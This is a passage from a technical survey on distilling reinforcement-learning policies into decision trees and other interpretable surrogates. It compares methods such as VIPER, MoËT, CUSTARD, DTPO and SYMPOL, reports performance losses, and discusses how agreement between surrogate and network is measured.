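They also object to DAgger's extra data because it includes states that the surrogate visits but the network might never encounter, and these can change the tree's structure. Their method uses only the network's own episodes, which brings back covariate shift. In the corridor, these episodes cover only states 0 to −8, where going right loses nothing. The method would therefore pick the better policy but estimate its gap as 0, when it is actually 0.5.

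With large trees, which can follow the network closely, the error from this shift is small. For small trees Li and colleagues add a fixed penalty α for every disagreement, so the tree T minimises

$$\sum_{s}\Big(-A(s,T(s)) + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[T(s)\neq\pi^*(s)]\Big),$$

where the sum runs over the network's recorded states and the last factor is 1 if tree and network disagree and 0 otherwise. On cart-pole with a limit of three nodes, the return was 17.8 without the penalty and 175.7 with it, out of 200. At 31 nodes, the version without the penalty reached 199.2 and no longer needed it.

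In Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80, Li and colleagues' method scored about as well as VIPER, and its tree stayed much closer to the states the network visits. The distance between the two state distributions, which is zero if they are identical, was 0.087 for their tree and 0.345 for VIPER's. When they restricted VIPER to the network's own games, its tree stayed as close to the network's states as theirs did, but it scored −7.6, compared with 21 for theirs. So VIPER needs the extra data to play well, at least at this size, but that data moves its tree away from the states the network visits. They repeated the experiment only three times.

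Dispoto and colleagues also work from a fixed set of the network's episodes and combine advantages with a penalty for disagreeing. Their surrogate is a linear policy, a form of logistic regression, which gradient descent can train directly. They start from a lower bound on the surrogate's return relative to the network's:

$$-\,\text{gap} \;\ge\; \mathbb{A} - \frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)^3}\,D^2.$$

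In this formula, 𝔸 is the average advantage of the surrogate's actions over the network's states, D is the largest difference between the two policies' action probabilities in any state, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. If γ = 0.99 and rewards are at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, but the coefficient of D² is 495,000. The bound is therefore informative only if the two policies nearly coincide in every state. In the algorithm, Dispoto and colleagues replace this coefficient with a weight they set by hand, and D² with a sum of squared differences, so the bound motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

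Their experimental results fit the theory about u. On a pendulum task in which small errors quickly compound, adding the advantage term to plain imitation raised the average return and made it less variable. In mountain car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, errors did little harm and plain imitation was enough. They also distilled a trading policy, built from boosted trees rather than a neural network, into a linear one. The linear policy's weights revealed a simple rule, which is to buy when the volume of bids at the best price exceeds the volume of offers and to sell short when offers exceed bids.

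In the wind-farm study, the actions are continuous amounts of power, so Bruninx and colleagues can't count disagreements. Plain distillation minimises the average squared difference between the network's action aᵢ and the surrogate's âᵢ. Their value-oriented distillation multiplies each term by a weight that depends on the money gᵢ earned in that quarter of an hour:

$$L = \operatorname{average}_i\big[(\hat a_i - a_i)^2\cdot\omega(g_i)\big].$$

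Prices are sometimes so favourable or unfavourable that the return is much the same whatever the controller does, so a high return doesn't by itself mean that the action mattered. Bruninx and colleagues partly correct for this by basing each weight on the profit relative to a simple price-threshold controller. They cap extreme values, scale the result to between −1 and 1, and apply an exponential so that every weight is positive.

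The weighting reduced the cost of imbalances by almost 8%, from €0.63 to €0.58 per megawatt of capacity per settlement period, but the surrogate's actions were no closer to the network's overall. Bruninx and colleagues call the improvement relatively small. One reason may be that the weights vary little. With an ordinary exponential, the largest is at most about seven times the smallest, whereas VIPER's weights can range from zero to the entire remaining return. Bruninx and colleagues mention that the weights could instead come from Q-values, which would make the method similar to VIPER.

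### More flexible trees and better training states

Ordinary trees can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes, so they must approximate a diagonal with a staircase. Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues demonstrate this in *MoËT* (2019) on a square grid where the best policy is to leave by the left exit from below the diagonal and by the right exit from above it. VIPER's tree needed 9 nodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 21 on a 10 × 10 grid, while their own model needed 3 on every grid.

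MoËT (mixture of expert trees) consists of several small trees and a gate that chooses among them in each state x. The gate computes a weighted sum of the state variables for each tree and converts the sums into probabilities gⱼ(x). On the 5 × 5 grid, it learned to switch between two one-leaf trees at the line 1.06x + 1.11y = 4, which is roughly the diagonal.

Training has to settle two questions at once, namely which tree should handle which states and what each tree should do there. MoËT alternates between them. For each recorded state xᵢ with the network's action yᵢ, it computes the responsibility of tree j,

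$$h_{ij} = \frac{g_j(x_i)\,P_j(y_i\mid x_i)}{\sum_{l} g_l(x_i)\,P_l(y_i\mid x_i)},$$

where Pⱼ is the probability that tree j gives to the network's action. A tree has a high responsibility for a state if the gate favours it there and it predicts the action well. The algorithm then refits each tree with these responsibilities as weights, adjusts the gate by gradient descent to match them, and starts again. Vasic and colleagues run this procedure inside VIPER's loop in place of CART.

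In its basic form, MoËT averages the predictions of all its trees, which makes a decision hard to trace. A second version uses only the tree that the gate ranks highest. Each decision then consists of a few linear comparisons followed by one path through a tree, which a solver can process as logical rules.

Engelhardt and colleagues use oblique trees, which can draw a slanted boundary at every node, and compare three sources of training states on seven control tasks: the network's own episodes, random points from a box somewhat larger than the region the network visits, and a loop much like DAgger, which they call ITER. ITER starts with 20,000 states from the network. In each of ten rounds, it trains ten trees, takes the tree with the highest return so far, and adds 1,000 of the states that tree visited, labelled by the network. The table gives the depth a tree needed to solve each task,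 summed over the seven tasks. A plus sign means that for some tasks no tree up to depth 10 was good enough, and these count as 10.

| Source of training states | Ordinary trees | Oblique trees |
|---|---|---|
| Network's episodes | 38+ | 37+ |
| Random points in a box | not tested | 35+ |
| ITER | 35+ | 18 |

Slanted boundaries and better data together halved the total depth, though neither achieved much alone. For the simulated moon landing, ITER produced an oblique tree of depth 2 with 31 parameters, compared with 9,797 in the network.

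Random points worked well for the moon landing and cart-pole, and on a pendulum task they produced an oblique tree of depth 6, compared with depth 9 from the network's episodes. They did worse than the episodes on acrobot, a task with a two-jointed arm, and on the version of mountain car with three fixed actions. Some random points describe states that can't physically occur, and others describe states where the network was never trained to act sensibly. In mountain car, the network pushes right in a corner of the state space that no episode reaches, and a tree trained on random points wastes splits reproducing this. ITER avoids the problem because it only uses states that some policy has reached. A full cart-pole run takes 2,040 seconds with ITER, compared with 187 with the network's episodes, mainly because ITER has to test so many trees.

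Oblique trees are shallower but harder to interpret. The single test in their cart-pole tree is

$$4.904\,x - 0.183\,v + 19.150\,\theta + 1.520\,\omega \le -0.0003,$$

with the cart's position x and velocity v and the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω. Such a sum of metres, angles and speeds has no direct physical meaning. Engelhardt and colleagues therefore varied one coefficient at a time and measured the return. The angle mattered most, and setting the coefficient of the cart's velocity to zero made essentially no difference. The size of a coefficient is not a reliable guide, because in many other trees the largest did not belong to the most important variable.

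Covariate shift takes another form when several agents act together. The first of two algorithms in *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies VIPER to each agent separately while the other agents keep their networks. Each tree therefore learns to cooperate with networks, but in use it must cooperate with other trees, which make different mistakes. The second algorithm, also called MAVIPER, runs all the trees together to collect states and grows them in parallel, one level at a time. Before each split, it predicts what the other agents' finished trees will do and discards the states in which too few agents would act correctly, because one agent's correct action is of little use there. In the paper's experiments, the trees trained together coordinated better than those trained separately.

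## How much performance the surrogate loses

On simple control tasks, a distilled tree can achieve almost the same return as its network, but on simulated running robots it may lose about half the return. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) report returns on ten standard tasks. For each task, they recorded the actions a trained network chose in many states and fitted a tree with at most 1,024 leaves to this record. The table shows the returns before pruning. The figures after ± are presumably standard deviations over test episodes. The last row is for the half-cheetah tree that Bastani and colleagues distilled with VIPER in 2018, for which they report no spread.

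| Task | Network's return | Tree's return | Tree size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −84 ± 25 | −86 ± 44 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Cart-pole | 500 ± 0 | 488 ± 59 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Mountain car | −101 ± 10 | −102 ± 11 | up to 340 leaves |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Pendulum | −174 ± 107 | −207 ± 212 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Moon landing | 149 ± 34 | 233 ± 58 | up to 1,024 leaves |
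| Moon landing, continuous | 262 ± 64 | 236 ± 96 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| HalfCheetah | 8,898 ± 124 | 5,023 ± 356 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| Walker2d | 3,917 ± 401 | 1,815 ± 1,061 | up to 1,024 leaves |
| HalfCheetah (VIPER, 2018) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 nodes |

Swimmer, HalfCheetah and Walker2d are simulated jointed bodies that earn reward by moving forward. Negative returns are better the closer they are to zero. The trees lost almost nothing on acrobot, mountain car and Swimmer, and 2% on cart-pole. They lost 44% on HalfCheetah and 54% on Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic attribute these two losses to the limit on the number of leaves.

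In the moon landing with fixed actions, the tree scored 233, far better than its network. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network was overfitted and that the simpler policy generalised better. The network was also weak. Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, trained a network on the same task with the same algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a common policy-gradient method), and it scored 241. The tree therefore did about as well as a competent network.

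Percentage losses can mislead, as the two HalfCheetah rows show. VIPER's tree lost only 4% of its network's return, but that 2018 network had less than half the return of the 2026 one. The 2026 tree lost 44% and still scored higher than the 2018 network. VIPER's tree was also larger. A tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, so its 9,757 nodes correspond to 4,879 leaves, almost five times the limit in the newer study. The two studies may also have used different versions of the simulation.

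Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) systematically compared kinds of surrogate in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*. They distilled expert networks into small programs and evaluated the programs' interpretability without human participants. No class of policy had the best balance of interpretability and performance on every task, so a good result for trees on one task is a weak reason to choose trees for another.

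### Problems that barely affect the average return

Ringer and Tokic's cart-pole tree kept the pole up for an average of 488 of 500 steps, with a standard deviation of 59, so the loss was uneven across episodes. For example, 24 episodes of 500 steps and one of 198 would give the same mean and standard deviation, though the real episodes may have looked different. An engineer who needs the pole to stay up will care more about the share of failed episodes than about a 2% loss of return.

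The Walker2d tree's returns have a standard deviation of 1,061, compared with 401 for its network. Ringer and Tokic count this task as solved at a return of 1,500, which they chose because it requires steady forward movement. The tree's average return of 1,815 exceeds that threshold by less than a third of a standard deviation, so many of its episodes probably fell short.

Even a tree with a perfect return can be a poor controller. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a student seminar project, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) distilled a network that balances a pole on a cart, using a continuous force between −3 and 3, into a tree at most seven tests deep. Like the network, the tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test episodes. But it switched rapidly between pushing left and pushing right, while the network varied its force smoothly.

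The tree switches abruptly between forces because each leaf outputs a fixed value. As the pole approaches the upright position, the network can reduce its force gradually, but the tree applies the same force until the state crosses a threshold and then jumps to another leaf's value. The pole overshoots, the tree pushes it back, and the pole keeps swinging around the upright position. On a real machine, this could wear out the mechanical parts, but it doesn't affect the return, which depends only on how long the pole stays up.

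Al-Tamari and Kadour give no switching rate. Their account of the swing is also inconsistent, because they report that the pole oscillates between about −0.5 and 0.5 radians, although an episode counts as failed beyond 0.209 radians. They propose filtering rapid changes out of the tree's output but did not test this. Filtering would also delay the controller's response, so the balancing would need testing again.

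Other readable surrogates can act smoothly. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for programs that imitate a neural network driving a simulated racing car, and found that such programs can follow smoother trajectories than the network. A program can calculate its output with a formula, so a small change in the state need not make the output jump. However, Bastani and colleagues point out that networks outperformed such programs even on cart-pole.

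### Separating the limits of trees from the losses of imitation

A distilled tree may lose return because no tree of its size could do better, or because imitation failed to find the best tree of that size. Let J(N) be the network's return, J(S) the surrogate's, and J* the highest return that any tree within the size limit can earn. Then

$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{J(N) - J^{*}}_{\text{limits of the tree}} + \underbrace{J^{*} - J(S)}_{\text{losses of imitation}}.$$

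For most tasks, nobody knows J*, the best return a tree within the limit can achieve, but it is at least the return J(D) of any other tree D within that limit, such as one trained directly by reinforcement learning. Imitation therefore accounts for at least J(D) − J(S) of the gap between the network N and the surrogate S, and the limit on the tree accounts for at most J(N) − J(D).

Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, designed a task in which imitation fails even though a good small tree exists. An agent drives along a three-lane road and observes only its position. One lane has no potholes but gives less reward than the other two, which have potholes that reduce reward. A network can learn where the potholes are and change lanes to avoid them. A shallow tree has too few leaves to store all those positions, so it does better by staying in the lane without potholes.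 VIPER trains the tree to copy the network's lane changes, but the tree makes them in the wrong places and hits potholes. More data would not help, because the network's actions are the wrong target for such a small tree.

Topin and colleagues' own method, CUSTARD, changes the task so that every solution is equivalent to a tree. At the start of each decision, the agent receives only a range for each number in the state. It can test whether a number is above or below a threshold, and each test incurs a small penalty and narrows the range. After enough tests, it takes an action in the original task, and the ranges reset. The action depends only on the test results, so the tests form the inner nodes of a tree and the actions form its leaves. Any reinforcement learning algorithm, suitably modified, can train a neural network on this altered task. Topin and colleagues then convert the network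 into the equivalent tree and discard the network.

In the pothole task, CUSTARD's trees earned more than VIPER's under a depth limit. Without a limit, CUSTARD's best version reached 49.18 of a possible 50, compared with 46.31 for VIPER's best. On cart-pole, where both had to use trees of depth two, VIPER earned the full 200 and CUSTARD between 198.7 and 200. In an item-assembly task, both could reach the optimal return, but CUSTARD did so with an average depth of 3.9, compared with 5.7 for VIPER when it imitated a deep Q-network. CUSTARD's penalty for each test discourages unnecessary ones, whereas VIPER also copies needless complications in the network's behaviour.

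Two newer methods work on the original task. DTPO (decision tree policy optimization), by Vos and Verwer, starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. The tree controls the system for 10,000 steps, and the algorithm estimates which actions turned out better than expected. It raises the target probabilities of those actions, lowers the others, and fits a new tree to the targets. It keeps the new tree only if that tree improves the training objective, and repeats the process 1,500 times. It then returns the best deterministic tree it tested.

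SYMPOL, by Marton and colleagues, trains a decision tree by gradient descent, even though an ordinary tree has no useful gradient. It computes the result of each test in the tree from a smooth function. It rounds that result to 0 or 1 when the tree chooses an action, but leaves out the rounding when it calculates the gradient. The policy that collects rewards during training is therefore always an ordinary tree and needs no conversion afterwards.

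The next table compares these directly trained trees with distilled ones. The figures for the moon landing, the continuous pendulum and cart-pole come from Marton and colleagues, who limited distilled trees to a depth of eight and SYMPOL's to seven. They distilled with a simplified version of VIPER, which they found worked about as well as the original for small trees. The other figures come from Vos and Verwer, who compared DTPO with VIPER and limited all trees to 16 leaves. The network in their rows is the deep Q-network.

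| Task | Network | Trained directly | Distilled | Loss due to imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 500 | 476 | all 24 |
| Pendulum, continuous force | −191 | −323 | −854 | at least 531 of 663 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.67 | at least 0.19 of 0.31 |
| Moon landing | 241 | −57 | −150 | at least 93 of 391 |
| Cart-pole with swing-up | 599 | 414 | 444 | unknown |
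| Pendulum, two forces | −154 | −628 | −207 | unknown |

For the continuous pendulum, at least 80% of the loss comes from imitation, since a directly trained tree no deeper than the distilled one performed far better. For tic-tac-toe, imitation accounts for at least 61% of the loss. For the last two tasks, the comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from imitation, because the directly trained tree performed worse than the distilled one.

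On the moon-landing task, SYMPOL's tree scored almost 300 points less than the network, but the limits of small trees may account for little of this loss. In the continuous version of the task, Ringer and Tokic pruned a distilled tree to 32 leaves and still measured a return of 206. The comparison is loose because the two versions have different actions and Ringer and Tokic's trees may use more flexible tests. Still, it suggests that direct training also fails to find good trees even when they exist.

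### Rounding a soft tree

Soft trees, whose splits are gradual, can lose more performance if researchers round them after training, so that each node uses only one state variable and the tree follows a single path instead of blending the outputs of many leaves. In Marton and colleagues' experiments, rounding reduced the return on cart-pole from 500, the same as the network's, to 128, and on the continuous pendulum from −310 to −1,343. Soft trees like those in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees* (Coppens and colleagues, 2019) avoid this loss if they are left soft, but they are then hard to read.

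Distilling a soft tree is a better way to harden it than rounding. In *SkillTree*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran their soft trees on four robot-arm tasks, recorded the choices and used CART to fit ordinary trees to them. With 64 leaves, the new trees completed more subtasks on average than the soft trees on two tasks (3.06 compared with 2.90, and 2.42 compared with 1.90), slightly fewer on one (2.52 compared with 2.58) and the same number on the other (2.00). Fitting a new tree can rearrange the tests, while rounding keeps the soft tree's structure.

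Marton and colleagues summarise the loss from conversion with Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar R_{\text{trained}} - \bar R_{\text{applied}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{trained}}$ is the trained model's average return in validation, and $\bar R_{\text{applied}}$ is the average return in testing for the model that people read. By convention, a value above 0.8 counts as a large effect.

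| Method | Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Distilled tree, depth 5 | 3.449 |
| Distilled tree, depth 8 | 2.527 |
| Rounded soft tree | 3.126 |
| SYMPOL | −0.019 |
| Neural network, not converted | 0.306 |
| Soft tree, not rounded | 0.040 |

These d values measure the loss in return relative to how much returns vary, so a small loss can produce a large d when returns hardly vary. The depth-8 trees have a d of 2.5, yet they scored −75 on acrobot, compared with −72 for the network, and 96 on continuous mountain car, compared with 95. SYMPOL's d near zero should be expected, since the method converts nothing, and it doesn't mean that the trees perform well. One of them scored −57 on the moon-landing task.

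### What direct training costs

Direct training doesn't need especially large amounts of data or time. DTPO used about 15 million environment steps and VIPER used 14.7 million, including 10 million to train the network. DTPO usually finished within two hours, while VIPER could take eight, although Vos and Verwer had not optimised VIPER's code. SYMPOL took less than 30 seconds per million steps, about as long as training a network.

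The main drawback is unreliable training. If a test at the top of the tree changes, many states end up in different leaves, and the policy can change completely. SYMPOL therefore gradually increases the amount of data it collects between updates, up to 128 times the initial amount. DTPO fits each tree from scratch, so with a small batch of data it would lose what earlier trees had learned. Vos and Verwer report that DTPO can get stuck in local optima, where no small change improves the tree although a much better tree exists.

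Distillation remains the better choice in many tasks where a good network is available. On a 12 × 12 grid of ice with holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.62 and DTPO's scored 0.15. In 13 of Vos and Verwer's 17 tasks, VIPER's 16-leaf trees came within 6% of the deep Q-network's return or exceeded it. Some of those networks were poor, so a tree could match its network and still perform badly. In a three-dimensional navigation task, the deep Q-network and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while DTPO's tree scored 49.3.

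Vos and Verwer attribute this pattern to the training algorithms. They say VIPER does well where deep Q-networks do, and DTPO does well where PPO, the algorithm it is modeled on, does. This explanation fits the ice grid, where PPO scored 0.01, and the navigation task, where it scored 53.2. It doesn't fit the pendulum with two forces, where PPO's network scored −149, slightly better than the deep Q-network, but DTPO's tree scored only −628. The experiment also leaves out an obvious alternative, distilling the PPO network in tasks where the deep Q-network fails.

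Marton and colleagues' distilled trees also scored about as well as SYMPOL in some grid-world tasks, where an agent moves between squares. In a task with a locked door, depth-8 trees scored 0.961 and SYMPOL scored 0.959. In one with lava at a fixed position, the trees scored 0.954 and SYMPOL 0.939. The researchers attribute these close results to simple, non-random environments, which make distillation easy. In a larger grid with lava, the distilled tree scored 0.799 and SYMPOL 0.953.

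A directly trained tree also can't explain a network already in use, because it is a separate policy. Marton and colleagues read SYMPOL's tree for the task with lava at a fixed position and discovered that the agent had only learned to follow the wall and avoid stepping into lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. Networks trained on the same task failed in the same way, but the tree could not have proved this, so Marton and colleagues had to test the networks directly.

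### What makes the loss larger or smaller

The largest losses in Ringer and Tokic's study occurred in tasks with many state variables and several continuous actions. In Gymnasium, HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have 17 state variables and six torques that the policy sets at every step. Swimmer, where the tree lost nothing, has eight state variables and two torques. A tree with constant leaves can produce at most one distinct action per leaf. With 1,024 leaves, it could cover every combination of 32 levels for each of two torques, but for six torques, even four levels each would make 4,096 combinations. A good policy doesn't need every combination, so this only roughly indicates why the limit matters more for HalfCheetah.

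Wen and colleagues' robot arms also have many state variables and continuous actions. They first distilled a network into ordinary trees with about 1,000 leaves:

| Task | State numbers | Network | Distilled tree, about 1,000 leaves | SkillTree, 64 leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, first set of subtasks | 60 | 3.08 ± 0.46 | 2.11 ± 0.92 | 3.06 ± 0.65 |
| Kitchen, second set of subtasks | 60 | 2.82 ± 1.08 | 1.16 ± 0.78 | 2.52 ± 0.82 |
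| Drawer, lamp and slider | 21 | 2.80 ± 1.42 | 1.02 ± 0.20 | 2.42 ± 0.49 |
| Tidying an office | 97 | 1.48 ± 0.96 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.00 ± 0.00 |

The scores are average numbers of completed subtasks. SkillTree did much better with far fewer leaves because its tree only has to choose one of 8 or 16 learned skills. A neural network then controls the joints for ten steps to carry out that skill. An engineer can therefore see why the arm reached for the kettle, but not why it moved along a particular path.

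The pendulum results allow a comparison of action types in a task with few state variables. With a choice of two forces, VIPER's 16-leaf tree scored −207. With a continuous force, Ringer and Tokic's tree also scored −207, but with a limit of 1,024 leaves, and Marton and colleagues' depth-8 tree scored −854. The networks and distillation methods also differed, so the type of action does not explain the whole gap. None of these studies varied the number of state variables and the type of action separately.

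The tree size needed varies widely between tasks. Vos and Verwer found near-optimal trees with 4 leaves for cart-pole and 16 for the pendulum with two forces, but cart-pole with swing-up needed 64 to 128. These are the best of six training runs, so a single run may need a larger tree. For ordinary cart-pole, *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* tested trees from depth 2 to depth 9, and both ordinary and soft trees matched the network's performance.

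Ringer and Tokic looked for the smallest adequate tree by pruning. Their algorithm counts how often the tree passes through each node while controlling the system, and removes the least visited nodes in batches. Some rarely visited nodes handle critical states, so it measures the return after each removal. If the return is too low, it restores the batch and tries each half separately. The lowest return it accepts at step i is

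$$R_{\min,i} = \min\big(\max(R_{i-1}-\Delta,\ \Phi),\ R_{\text{base}}-\Delta\big),$$

where $R_{i-1}$ is the return after the previous step, $R_{\text{base}}$ is the return of the unpruned tree, Δ is the largest loss allowed per step, and Φ is the lowest return allowed overall. Suppose the unpruned tree earns 200, Δ is 10 and Φ is 160. The first pruned tree must earn at least 190. If it earns exactly that, the next must earn 180, and the requirement can fall to 160 but no further. If a pruned tree happens to score 230, the next one still only has to reach 190.

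This procedure reduced the cart-pole tree to six leaves without losing performance. On the continuous moon-landing task, the return fell from 236.5 with 1,024 leaves to 136.8 with 121, then rose to 206.4 with 32 and dropped to 168.2 with 31. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because the return per episode has a standard deviation of about 95, and it takes around 90 test episodes to reduce the standard error of the mean to 10. Anyone who picks the 32-leaf tree for its high score should therefore retest it on new episodes.

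With better input features, a small tree can be enough. Al-Tamari and Kadour gave their tree an extra input, θ + K·ω, where θ is the pole's angle, ω its angular velocity and K a constant. This sum lets an ordinary tree draw a diagonal boundary with a single test. They credit it with keeping the tree shallow but report no comparison without it. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kohler and colleagues let the tests combine several meaningful features and report that the resulting programs match their networks. Vos and Verwer deliberately chose tasks with informative state variables. If their trees had received camera images, each test would have compared the brightness of a single pixel with a threshold.

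## How agreement with the network is measured

A tree can match its network's return and still choose different actions, so learning about the network from the tree also requires measuring how closely the two agree. The same surrogate can score well on one measure of agreement and badly on another. Bewley, who lists most of the measures below, complains that researchers often train a surrogate on one measure and judge it by another.

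### Six measures

Let N be the network, S the surrogate, and $d^N$ and $d^S$ their state distributions. For discrete actions, the usual measure is **agreement on the network's own states**:

$$F_N=\Pr_{s\sim d^N}\big[S(s)=N(s)\big].$$

To measure fidelity, researchers run the network, record the states it visits, and count how often the surrogate would have chosen the same action. This is suitable for predicting a network that will stay in use, but it gives no information about states the network never visits. Fidelity can also be high for a surrogate that has learned nothing. If a network chooses the same action in 90% of its states, a rule that always gives that action has a fidelity of 90%. In two Atari games, Qian and colleagues left out the logistic regression for one type of network because its recorded episodes contained only one action, which a constant rule would have matched every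 time.

**Agreement on the surrogate's states**, $F_S$, has the same formula with $d^S$ in place of $d^N$. As in DAgger, the surrogate chooses the actions and the network only labels the states. This measure includes the states that the surrogate reaches through its own errors, but the network may never have trained in those states, so its actions there can be arbitrary. A surrogate can also score well by getting stuck. If a tree steers a robot into a corner where the network would also push forward, the two agree at every step from then on, even if the network would never have entered the corner.

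**Agreement on selected states** covers only a set C that someone considers important:

$$F_C=\Pr_{s\sim d^N}\big[S(s)=N(s)\mid s\in C\big].$$

C could contain the critical states, such as those where VIPER's weight (the return lost by taking the worst action) exceeds some threshold. If 1% of the network's states are critical, a surrogate can agree with the network in 99% of states and disagree in every critical one, which $F_C$ would show. The result depends on the choice of C. VIPER's weight is computed from the network's own Q-value estimates, so the threshold leaves out states whose danger the network has failed to learn.

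The **difference in return**, J(N) − J(S), compares only average total reward, so it can be zero even when the surrogate does better than the network from some starting positions and worse from others.

The **difference between value functions** avoids this cancellation. The value of a state is the return a policy collects from there on. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, start both policies from the same m test states, estimate the values $\hat V_N$ and $\hat V_S$ from the resulting episodes, and calculate

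$$\text{NRMSE}=\frac{1}{\max_s|\hat V_S(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(\hat V_N(s)-\hat V_S(s)\big)^2}.$$

Two policies can have the same value but choose different actions. Measured agreement depends on the test states, which may include some that neither policy would reach on its own.

The **difference between the distributions of visited state-action pairs** is the strictest measure. Let ρ(s,a) be the share of steps in which a policy is in state s and takes action a. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares $\rho_N$ and $\rho_S$ with their average M:

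$$D=\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\rho_N\log_2\frac{\rho_N}{M}+\tfrac12\sum_{s,a}\rho_S\log_2\frac{\rho_S}{M}.$$

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pair in common. Bewley points out that a surrogate with zero divergence is the same policy as the network, though this holds only in the states they visit. A small tree is unlikely to reach zero, and above zero, a lower divergence doesn't always bring higher fidelity or return.

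All six measures compare what the policies do or earn, and none of them compares the reasons for an action.

### Two routes round an obstacle

In the grid below, an agent starts at o and has to reach x, moving one square at a time and losing one point per move. The hash signs mark an obstacle.

```
.  .  .  .  .
o  #  #  #  x
.  .  .  .  .
```

The upper and lower routes both take six moves. Suppose the network and surrogate A both take the shortest way from every square, but at the start the network chooses the upper route and surrogate A chooses the lower one. Surrogate B also takes the lower route from the start. From any square in the upper row except the one directly above x, it goes back to the start and then takes the lower route.

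| Measure | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the network's squares | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Agreement on the surrogate's squares | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Difference in return | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in value over all squares (NRMSE) | 0 | 0.33 |
| Divergence of visited state-action pairs | 1 | 1 |

Both surrogates get exactly the same return as the network, but in a run from the start, neither makes any of the network's moves. Using either one to predict whether the robot will pass through the upper corridor would give the wrong answer. This happens with surrogate A despite 83% agreement, because a single disagreement at the start puts it on a different route from the network. For surrogate B, agreement is 17% or 83%, depending on which policy's squares one counts.

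### What 98% agreement means over an episode

Suppose a surrogate agrees with its network in 98% of steps and its errors are independent of each other. The probability that an episode of 200 steps contains no disagreement is

$$0.98^{200}\approx 0.018,$$

so only about 1.8% of episodes are free of disagreements, and the average episode has four. For half of the episodes to be free of them, agreement would have to reach about 99.65%.

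Disagreements are rarely independent in practice, because a system can stay for many steps in a region where the two policies differ. With 200-step episodes, a fidelity of 98% could mean four disagreements in every episode, or disagreement at every step in 2% of episodes and none in the other 98%. The share of episodes without disagreement is therefore worth reporting separately.

Surrogates with the same perfect return can differ in fidelity. Vasic and colleagues report that on cart-pole, the best versions of MoËT, their mixture of small trees, and VIPER's best tree all earned the full 200, but the mixtures agreed with the network more than 99% of the time and VIPER's tree 97%. If disagreements were independent from step to step, about 13% of 200-step episodes would have none at 99% agreement, compared with 0.2% at 97%. In Pong, too, all the surrogates reached the maximum score and the mixtures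 had higher fidelity. In the moon-landing task, the mixtures had both higher fidelity than VIPER's trees and a higher best return, over 260 compared with around 215. The network itself scored only 191, so the best mixture must have acted differently in some states that affect the return, and a fidelity percentage doesn't identify those states.

### Continuous actions

When actions are continuous, two policies almost never choose exactly the same action, so researchers measure the distance between their actions. *ORCAID* uses the mean squared error on test data. This measure ignores the order of the errors. A force that is always 0.1 too high has the same mean squared error as one that alternates between 0.1 too high and 0.1 too low, but the first pushes the system to one side and the second makes it shake. Al-Tamari and Kadour encountered this problem with their pole-balancing tree. Its forces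 closely followed the network's on identical recorded states, and the rapid switching appeared only when the tree was in control.

Plotting both policies' actions over time doesn't reliably measure how well they agree. Bewley criticises a 2019 study of a car-following controller for judging its surrogate by such a plot. After the first small difference in their actions, the cars driven by the two policies are in different states, so the curves no longer show what the policies would do in the same situation.

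The surrogate in *DreamTest* (2026) is a world model, which predicts both what an agent does and how the environment responds. Testers use it to find situations in which the agent is likely to fail, then check those situations in the real simulator. *DreamTest* therefore reports separately whether the model reproduces the agent's actions, whether its predicted states follow the real ones, and whether its episodes end at about the right time. The model explained 82% of the variance in the agent's actions in a parking task, 79% for a simulated humanoid, and 64% for a car that steers by camera images. Its errors in the predicted states grew with the length of the prediction, which is acceptable for this purpose because the model only has to rank risky situations ahead of harmless ones.

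### Experiments in which the measures come apart

In the mountain-car task, Dahlin and colleagues found that trees performed about as well as their deep Q-network once the trees agreed with it in about 80% of states. They measured agreement on an even grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities, not on the states the network visits. A tree can disagree with the network in a fifth of this grid without performing worse if the car never reaches those states. The network's performance was also easy to match, since it took an average of 154 steps to reach the hilltop, while Ringer and Tokic's network took about 101. For both reasons, the 80% figure does not show how much agreement other tasks require.

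Agreement on the grid predicted the return better than value error did. As ordinary trees grew deeper, their agreement rose steadily, and from depth 7 they matched or slightly exceeded the network's return, but their value error also rose slightly. In cart-pole, neither measure clearly tracked the return of the soft trees. Dahlin and colleagues suggest this is because their grid extends to the limits of the track while episodes start almost exactly at the centre, so many test states hardly ever occur.

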